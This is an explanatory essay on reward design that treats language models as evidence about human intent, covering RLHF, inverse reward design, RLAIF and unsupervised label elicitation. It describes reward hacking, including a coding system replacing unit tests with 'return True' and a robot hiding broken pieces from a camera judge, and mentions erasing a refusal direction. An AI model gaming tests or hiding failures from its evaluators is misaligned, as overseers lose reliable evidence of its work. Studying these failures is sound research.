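# Language models as a source of evidence about human intent in reward design

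## Rewards, intent, and evidence about intent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The system being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. An action may be an arm movement for a robot, and is usually a whole written response for a language model.

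The *principal* is the person or group whose goals the policy should serve, and the principal's *intent* is what they want done, including conditions they left unstated. A reward rarely captures all of that intent. Large language models learn a good deal about what people mean by their requests from being trained to predict a large body of human writing, so designers use them to write rewards and judge behaviour. How much to trust the results depends on what kind of evidence a model's answer is and how training affects that evidence.

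The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic loop with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, heating a cold room yields more reward than heating a warm one, and the policy settles into a sensible rule. The owner might also care about the gas bill, but the reward has no term for it, so a policy that heats all day with the windows open can score as well as one that uses less gas.

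The *proxy reward* is the score designers train on. The *true reward* is the score that would express the intent exactly. Nobody has the true reward written down, so experimenters substitute a hidden answer key or a stronger judge for it when measuring how far the proxy differs from it.

### Learning a reward from human ratings

Some goals are easy to recognise but very hard to put in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. The paper's solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. While the policy trains, software picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and a person marks which clip is better. A neural network, the *reward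 model*, learns to give the clips scores that match those choices, and the policy trains on the scores.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ with total scores $\hat r(\sigma^1)$ and $\hat r(\sigma^2)$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat r(\sigma^2)}.$$

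The probability that a rater chooses one clip over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring clip about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

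The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the benchmark experiments, the raters were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Their ratings therefore depended on how they interpreted someone else's short instruction, and a language model is in roughly the same position when a designer asks it to judge.

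For language models the recipe has three steps, which Lambert sets out: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its responses, then optimise the model against the reward model. The last step usually carries a penalty. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, and the second term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ holds it closer. Designers add the penalty because the reward model is itself only a proxy, and a policy with unlimited freedom to raise the score tends to find the places where the score is wrong.

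### Reward hacking

Suppose a programming system earns reward whenever its code passes the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on the alignment of learning agents, cites the case in which the system replaces the tests with a line that returns "True". Every test then passes, though the code may do nothing useful. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors while the true reward stalls or falls.

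Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen is still missing. Omitting something from the proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it takes some care to see when.

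Skalse and colleagues' main result is that, when a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The theorem concerns only what is possible, since it makes no assumption about the path that training takes through the space of policies, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. For evidence of how often hacking occurs in practice, they cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. Typically in such experiments, both rewards rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would miss the collapse.

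Researchers do not all define reward hacking in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward falls below that of a base policy, which represents behaviour without the optimisation. In a traffic simulation where the true reward is short commutes, a controller would have to produce longer commutes than typical human driving does. A policy that merely stops improving would not count, though its designers might still be training it for no benefit.

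### Intent as an unknown quantity

Write $\theta$ for the principal's intent, and treat it as unknown. The designer has a list of possibilities and a probability for each. A *channel* is any source whose output is evidence about $\theta$: a reward, a rating, an instruction, a model's verdict. A source is informative if seeing its output $x$ changes the probabilities over $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

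$$P(\theta \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(x \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

How much an output $x$ changes beliefs about the intent $\theta$ depends on $P(x \mid \theta)$, the probability that the source would produce $x$ if the intent were $\theta$. When that probability is the same for every $\theta$, it cancels and beliefs about the intent don't change. A rater who approves of everything therefore provides no evidence about intent, even if the approval is sincere. An output is informative when it would probably have been different had the principal wanted something else.

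Theorists have begun to routinely model the true reward as a random variable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does so because the agent has no access to the true reward. It models the proxy as an approximation, and its only restriction is that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. This means the designer writes the proxy from knowledge of what they want, with no further inside information about the world in which the agent will act.

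Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of treating the reward as evidence about the goal, rather than as the goal itself, in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind, and her reward covers those. If the robot then meets lava and treats the reward as the definition of its goal, it will drive straight through, since Alice assigned lava no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead interpret her reward in light of the maps she was thinking of when she wrote it. The reward provides a lot of evidence about what she wants on grass but none about lava, because any lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on a map without lava.

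Their formal assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that work in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a path $\xi$ (such as the number of grass and dirt cells), and $w^*$ gives each feature's true value to the designer. The expectation is over the paths a robot would take if it optimised the written weights $\tilde w$. The parameter $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that performs well on her training maps. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the weights she may have meant, given the weights she wrote.

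This gives the robot a range of possible true rewards. Planning for their average would discard the uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of them. On test maps with 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, although the robot that took the given reward literally also did worse in that setting.

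The method has drawbacks, which its inventors acknowledge. A robot that avoids whatever the reward leaves open will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The rewards are linear, the inference requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, and the error model treats a designer's mistakes as independent accidents, although real designers have systematic blind spots. The limit most relevant to language models is that inverse reward design identifies what the reward leaves unsettled but has no means of settling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to go back to the designer with questions, but it could also ask a language model.

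### Many kinds of evidence, one rule

A written reward is only one of the things people produce that carry information about what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single treatment for a long list of others. Each piece of human input counts as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal C$, some of them never spelled out. A *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the options can be compared by reward. The person then picks good options more often than bad ones:

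$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

When the options are two video clips and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The scheme's contribution is clearer in less obvious cases.

| What the person does | What they chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two clips | The two clips | The clips themselves |
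| Demonstrates the task | Every path they could have shown | The path they showed |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| Gives an instruction | The instructions they could have given | Any path consistent with the words |
| Writes a reward | The rewards they could have written | The behaviour that reward produces in training |

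Pressing a robot's off switch is a command, but it also indicates that the person prefers stopping to whatever the robot was about to do, since they could have left it alone. Similarly, instructions convey more when the listener considers what else the person could have said. For example, a robot that never moved would comply with "Do not go into the water," but someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, so the listener can rule that reading out.

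Language has a further advantage over written rewards, which *How to talk so AI will learn*, by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, illustrates with mushroom picking. A speaker can tell the learner which mushroom to pick now, or can describe what makes mushrooms good or bad in general. In the paper's simulations, instructions worked better when the learner had one choice to make, and descriptions worked better when it had to act alone for longer. A description can also cover things that are not present, such as a poisonous species the learner has yet to meet, or the lava that the written reward left out in the earlier example. However, the learner interprets language using its picture of the speaker, so it will draw the wrong inference if that picture is wrong.

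Jeon and colleagues combine several inputs by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid if the inputs are independent given the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the same assumption about a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments. The paper calls the assumption reasonable, but it is also strong. A designer who never thinks of lava will leave it out of every reward, so ten of these rewards provide no more evidence about lava than one does.

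It can also be unclear whose intent the inputs reveal. Jeon and colleagues point out that designers and end users may want different things, and that adapting a system to its users takes control away from its designers, which may suit a home robot but be unwise in a self-driving car. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

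### A robot that clears the floor

A robot might earn one point for each item it clears from the floor. The principal has one of two intents. Intent A is "tidy without breaking things" and intent B is "clear the floor no matter what". Before any evidence, each has probability 0.5.

A principal with intent A might well have written the reward "one point per item", since breakage never came to mind, and a principal with intent B would have been just as likely to write it. Because the two probabilities are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of A stays at 0.5. More training on this reward will make the robot clear floors faster, but it won't provide any evidence about what the principal wants for the vase.

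Now a designer gives a language model the principal's instruction and asks whether breakage is acceptable. The model answers that it is unwanted. Suppose it would give this answer with probability 0.9 if the intent were A and 0.2 if the intent were B. Then

$$P(A \mid \text{"unwanted"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

The opposite answer would have had probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 and would have lowered the probability of A to about 0.11, so the model's answer is informative either way.

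The model's answer can depend on the intent of a principal it has never met because the intent affects how the instruction is worded. People who care about their belongings tend to write "tidy up the living room", and people who do not care are more likely to write "get everything off the floor, I don't mind how". The model can use this difference because it has learned how people talk. If both principals would have used the same words, and the designer supplied nothing else about them, the model would have to give the same answer for both. That answer could still be a good guess about people in general, which belongs in the starting probabilities, but it would not distinguish one principal from another.

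The figures 0.9 and 0.2 are assumptions, and in a real case someone would have to measure them. The formula of Jeon and colleagues does not supply them, because it describes a person who chooses among options according to their own wants, and a language model has no stake in what happens to the vase. To learn how the model's answers vary with intent, one would have to test it on many principals whose intent is already known.

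### Two uses of a language model

A designer can use a language model to write the reward before training. For example, the model might write code that adds one point for each item cleared and subtracts ten for each item broken, and the policy then trains on that code. Eureka, a system that generates reward code for simulated robots, works in a similar way. People can read and test such a *written reward* before the robot moves. However, anything the code leaves out remains missing throughout training, and the policy may encounter situations where it matters thousands of times.

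The other use comes during training, when a *model judge* examines a record of each attempt by the robot and scores it, or compares two attempts. The result serves as reward or as a label for fitting a reward model. The best-known case is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model applies a written list of principles. A judge can respond to situations that nobody foresaw when training began. The drawback is that the policy being trained produces the material the judge evaluates.

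Rewarding the robot for passing can make a pass weaker evidence that nothing broke. Suppose the judge looks at camera images and passes 90% of the attempts in which nothing broke and 20% of those in which something did. If half of all attempts are clean, an attempt that passes has a 0.82 probability of being clean. But the 20% is an average over breakages by a robot before training, when it leaves the pieces in plain view. If the robot happens to sweep the pieces under the sofa, where the camera can't see them, the attempt passes and training makes sweeping more common. As sweeping spreads, the pass rate for attempts with breakage rises from 20% towards 90%. At 90%, a pass carries no information about breakage, because attempts with and without breakage are equally likely to pass, even though the judge is the same model applying the same standard.

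In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that, for evaluators in general, high scores go with real quality early in training. They expect strong optimisation to then move the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. A reward model trained on human ratings has the same weakness, so replacing the human rater with a language model does not remove it. The value of a model judge therefore depends on whether its verdicts are still evidence about intent once the policy has trained to obtain them, which cannot be determined from the judge's accuracy before training.

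## What a pretrained model knows about human intent

A robot has to assume something about a person's competence before it can infer anything about her goals from her behaviour. Suppose it watches its owner clear a room, and she steps around the vase every time. She presumably wants the vase intact, but someone who wanted to smash it and always chose the worst available action for doing so would move in exactly the same way.

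Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more behaviour cannot remove this ambiguity. They describe a person by two unknowns: a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which includes her biases and mistakes and turns any reward into behaviour. Her behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who can predict what she would do in every situation still has to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$.

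For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any goal. Earlier work on inferring rewards had found milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice, but this ambiguity is harmless, and observing an optimal agent in more environments resolves much of the remaining ambiguity. More environments don't help when the agent may be making mistakes.

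A wrong guess about the reward can lead to high *regret*, which is the gap between the long-term reward a policy earns and the highest achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, but some of the shortest programs give absurd descriptions of people.

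| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |

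Each program needs her policy plus a few extra lines. A program for a sensible account of her must also generate her policy, so it can't be much shorter, and it probably has to be longer because it must contain the size of every bias she has. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include the sizes of many such effects. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but a related point is proven. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether she wants the vase whole or broken.

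The same symmetry appears in the formula of Jeon and colleagues, where a person picks an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$. Multiplying both $\beta$ and $r$ by −1 leaves every probability unchanged. The formula gives sensible answers because researchers assume that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people choose good options more often than bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and show that observation alone cannot supply them. The theorem also applies to people inferring one another's goals, yet they often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

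### Text as a source of the missing assumptions

If a chess champion makes a weak move in a match for a large prize, almost anyone would call it a mistake. If he makes the same move against his young daughter, he may be letting her win. People tell the cases apart because they know how someone usually feels about a prize or a daughter. Novels, news reports and advice columns contain many explanations of behavior like these. A model that predicts such text well has to learn which motives people attribute to whom. The proposal is that designers can get the normative assumptions by querying such a model.

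The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour too, and a strange enough planner could have written everything people have said about their motives, even if those statements were false. A designer who relies on the model's answer is assuming that people mostly describe their motives correctly. That seems much safer than assuming perfect rationality, and most people already assume it when they talk to each other.

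Other objections concern how much a model can learn about intent from text. Passages that link an action to the actor's real goal may be rare, and goals are hard to put into words, so a model may mostly learn the goals that people can articulate and are willing to admit. It may also use a word like "flourishing" fluently but apply it to different things than its users would. Defenders of the proposal reply that text is a rich record of the world ("dogs are mammals" is a common sentence because dogs are mammals), and that more capable models will match words to things well enough. This reply is less convincing for situations that nobody has written about, where people have no settled view of what flourishing would involve.

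It is also unclear where a model's sensible answers come from. Most widely used models have been trained on human ratings, so their answers about motives may partly reflect the raters' views. Researchers can more easily see what pretraining alone provides by testing a *base model*, which is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained on human ratings or demonstrations.

### The latent value hypothesis

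One training method seems to depend on such knowledge. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model's judgements replace human ratings, and the judge can be the model being trained. In that case, the model compares two of its own responses under a *constitution*, a written list of principles such as "choose the less harmful response", and then trains on its verdicts. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, asks how this could help. It is odd for a model to produce harmful responses if it can already recognise them, but if it can't, its verdicts should be worthless as training data.

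Young's explanation is the *latent value hypothesis*: pretraining records human values in the model's internal representations, ordinary text generation makes little use of that record, and a constitution brings it out. A simple linear model makes the idea precise.

Let $h(x,y)$ be the list of numbers that represents a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ inside the network. Young assumes that the true safety of the response is

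$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^* \rangle + \epsilon,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up". The direction $v^*$ is the one along which responses become safer, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that stands for whatever the representation misses. The base model generates text according to a different direction, $w$:

$$\log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y), w \rangle + g(x),$$

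with $g(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Finally, a constitution $c$ activates a direction $v_c$, and the model prefers one response to another according to the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\langle h(x,y), v_c \rangle$.

Training on these preferences uses the usual penalised objective, with penalty strength $\beta$. The best policy under that objective multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the trained policy generates text according to

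$$w + \lambda v_c, \qquad \lambda = 1/\beta.$$

Training therefore tilts the generating direction towards the judging direction, and a weaker penalty tilts it further. For a small tilt, Young shows that average safety changes by

$$\lambda \langle \Sigma_w v_c, v^* \rangle + O(\lambda^2).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_w$ describes how features of the base model's responses vary together. If the features vary equally in all directions, with variance $s^2$, the change is about $\lambda s^2 \langle v_c, v^* \rangle$. Training then helps whenever the judging direction points even slightly the same way as true safety.

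Young's abstract states that the judging direction must track true values better than the generating direction does, but the theorem needs only a weaker condition. A model whose generation already lined up well with safety would still gain a little from a mediocre judge that pointed roughly the right way. The theorem is also local. Training changes which responses the policy produces, which changes $\Sigma_w$, so a judging direction that helped at the start may stop helping.

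The stronger condition matters for explaining why models so often judge better than they generate. Suppose a small fraction $\eta$ of the training text concerns values, such as ethics discussions or content moderation. Generation has to fit the whole corpus, so Young estimates that only about $\eta$ of $w$ points along $v^*$. A constitution that mentions harm directly should activate a direction much closer to $v^*$, which leaves a gap of about $1-\eta$. This argument is plausible but hardly a derivation, because it assumes that the constitution's direction is almost perfectly aligned with $v^*$.

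### A two-dimensional example

Young illustrates the model with only two features. Safety is the first coordinate, so $v^* = (1, 0)$. The base model generates along $w = (0.1, 0.995)$, which is almost indifferent to safety. A good constitution activates $(0.95, 0.31)$ and a bad one activates $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the good constitution's verdicts gives

$$(0.1, 0.995) + (0.95, 0.31) = (1.05, 1.305),$$

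and training on the bad one's gives $(-0.7, 1.595)$.

Suppose two responses differ only in safety, with the safe one at $(1, 0)$ and the harmful one at $(-1, 0)$. The safe response's log-probability minus the harmful one's is twice the first coordinate of the generating direction. For the base model, this difference is 0.2, so it would choose the safe response about 55% of the time if these were the only two options.

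| Policy | Generating direction | Safety component after rescaling to length 1 | Chance of the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 55% |
| After the good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 89% |
| After the bad constitution | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 | 20% |

The bad constitution works by the same mechanism as the good one. Plenty of internet text endorses cruelty and deception, and Young argues that a model will represent those norms too. If some wording activates a direction opposed to $v^*$, training on the resulting verdicts makes the policy worse than the base model. Young suggests that a constitution emphasising "authenticity" or "not being preachy" could have this effect without its writers intending or noticing it.

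Even the best constitution has a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation captures, and let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of true safety. With normally distributed values, someone who could see true safety and picked the better of two responses would get an average of $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$ above the mean. The model can only pick by the part it captures, which gives $\rho\,\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$. The shortfall is

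$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ the two averages are about 0.56 and 0.45 standard deviations. Collecting more judgements from the same model doesn't close the gap, because the missing part isn't in the model's representation. Young therefore expects a larger judge model to help more than additional judgements would, and cites experiments in which larger labelling models gave better results. Prompt wording can be a separate limit, since a model might represent values perfectly even if no prompt brings them out.

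### Where the information comes from

The objection that no new information enters the system can be expressed using the *data processing inequality*, under which processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. A model that only reprocesses its own outputs therefore seems to have nothing to gain. Young replies that the information was already inside the model but went unused during generation. Training moves it from the representations into the policy, so the total doesn't need to rise.

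As support, Young cites Arditi and colleagues, who found that in each of 13 chat models, a single direction governs whether the model refuses a request. Erasing the direction disabled refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The same direction exists in base models, before any training on human ratings. This is good evidence that pretraining creates some distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but much weaker evidence about finer questions of value, since refusing is a fairly blunt response.

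The reply also understates what the designer contributes. With the model held fixed in the example, whether training helped depended only on the constitution. The choice of constitution is therefore a small but important piece of outside information, supplied by a person with some idea of what they want.

The hypothesis depends mainly on the assumption that the constitution activates a direction close to $v^*$. Young acknowledges that the theory cannot predict which direction a constitution will activate from its text. The assumption that safety is linear can be relaxed fairly easily. If safety is any smooth function of the representation, light training helps when that function and the judge's score tend to rise together across the base model's responses.

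The theory fails for qualities, such as detail, that a response can have too little or too much of. A judge that always prefers more detail will improve terse responses and spoil long ones. The theory also treats $v^*$ as a single direction, though communities disagree about what counts as harmful. Young shows that when several values conflict strongly enough, no constitution can improve all of them at once. The paper contains no new experiments.

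### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did run experiments on base models. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples with no human labels at all. Each example is a claim to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The method searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

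$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each example $x_i$, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to the label $y_i$. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow one idea that the model recognises. It would also be high if every label were "true", since such labels are very predictable. The second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, prevents this by counting contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms.

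Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless avoids contradictions. It also makes each label easy to predict from the others, because both judgments express the same idea of harmlessness.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels. At each step it picks an example, which may be one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that is most probable under the model, given the other labelled examples. If this creates a contradiction, the algorithm tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keeps the one with the best score. It accepts the result if $U$ rises. If $U$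 falls by an amount $d$, it still accepts with probability $\exp(-d/T)$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls over time. A drop of 1 is accepted about 90% of the time at the start, and 37% of the time once $T$ reaches 1. Accepting drops early on helps the search escape from poor starting labels.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama base models on the finished labels and measured their accuracy on new examples. They compared this accuracy with that of models trained on reference labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. The examples came from three datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, GSM8K contains math problems with proposed solutions, and Alpaca contains pairs of assistant responses, labeled by which is more helpful and harmless.

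| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (answer key) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% (answer key) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the two tasks with answer keys, the model's own labels were almost as useful as the correct ones. On Alpaca they were better than human labels, by a modest 2.5 percentage points. The correct answer on Alpaca is the majority verdict of four people, while each human training label came from one person. A model that has learned what people in general find helpful could well predict a majority better than individual raters do, since each rater has some quirks.

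Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments with the answers removed from the files, and one of them independently reproduced the findings on another base model. They could not check whether the benchmarks were in Llama's training text, but the base models scored close to chance when asked directly: about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. Such scores would be surprising if the models had memorised the answers.

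ICM also addresses a version of the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Reversing every label in a set of pairwise comparisons creates no contradiction. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that relies on consistency alone, separates claims into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Wen and colleagues therefore had to score it using whichever assignment of labels was more accurate. ICM also uses the base model's probabilities, which help identify the true group because the word "true" is a more likely continuation after a true claim. In a test on TruthfulQA where all the starting labels were wrong, ICM's accuracy fell only moderately.

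### An assistant trained without human labels

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues had the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judge which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those judgments, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

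The two assistants scored about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of the company's reward models, built for Claude 4 Opus. It was a *held-out judge*, meaning that the company used it only to evaluate the assistants, not to train them, which rules out the most direct kind of reward hacking. People might still have ranked the assistants differently.

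Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models, and the results were less favourable to ICM. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. The difference was largest on two hard test sets, where it reached 66% and most of the other reward models were close to chance. ICM did better, by 6%, when the human-labelled set had only 512 pairs. Good human labels evidently contain information that the base model's own judgements lack, at least when there are enough of them.

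In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log of its probability under the model, which is the probability of the first answer times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Maximising coherence is the same as choosing the answers with the shortest description, when more probable answers get shorter codes. For example, a set of answers with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits. They prove that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. Their main theorem assumes some labelled examples, and the case with none rests partly on a conjecture.

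This suggests a reading of the Occam's razor result. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that the sensible account of a person would be very short in some contrived language. A pretrained model is in effect such a language. Ordinary human motives have short codes because they are common in its training text, while "she is trying to smash the vase and always failing" has a long one. As Qiu and colleagues put it, the supervision is already in the pretrained model. These methods should therefore work when the principal wants what the training text makes probable, and fail otherwise.

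### The poem test

Wen and colleagues built a task to show this failure. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only the preferred poem contained the word "sun". They told the base model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues designed the setup so that nothing in it could reveal the preference. They describe the failure in terms of *salience*, which is how readily a model draws on a concept when a question has several readings. When asked "Which poem is better?", the model draws on general ideas about poetic quality, which don't include mentioning the sun. It would have given the same verdicts for a reader who loved poems about the moon, so in Bayesian terms the verdicts provide no evidence about which reader it was judging for.

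*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that stating the preference in the prompt isn't always enough to fix the problem. It used a dataset of public statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method's answers tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy.

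A second dataset contained news-site comments, some toxic and some sexually explicit. Most methods labelled comments by toxicity about as much as by sexual explicitness, or more, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. In a third test, Canavan and colleagues added to mathematics problems a note in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. These results fit the idea that more salient distractions do more damage.

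These tests are limited evidence about ICM. Because of ICM's cost, Canavan and colleagues instead used repeated few-shot prompting, which earlier work had found about as accurate. In this method, a model labels examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels again. Unlike the other methods, it worked on the news-site comments, but it failed on the public statements. The tests of salience also used an 8-billion-parameter base model that answered without reasoning first. A larger model trained to follow instructions might well do better, but that training usually involves human feedback, and the model's answers would then no longer reflect pretraining alone.

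Canavan and colleagues also tested questions that have no single right answer. They mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give the political claims middling scores, but all the methods gave them scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics. A designer therefore can't rely on a middling score to show that the answer depends on the principal.

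In the other result, almost every method became poor at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones in a test set when at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe. The best results came from a 70-billion-parameter model with a classifier trained on labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. People use unsupervised methods where they have no correct labels, so they may not notice when one fails.

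### Shared and private intent

A principal's intent has two parts. *Shared intent* consists of wishes that most people in the same situation would have, such as not wanting a robot to break their things. *Private intent* consists of wishes that distinguish this principal from others, such as a preference for poems about the sun. A model can learn a great deal about shared intent from text, but it can learn about private intent from text only if the principal has written something relevant and the model has access to it.

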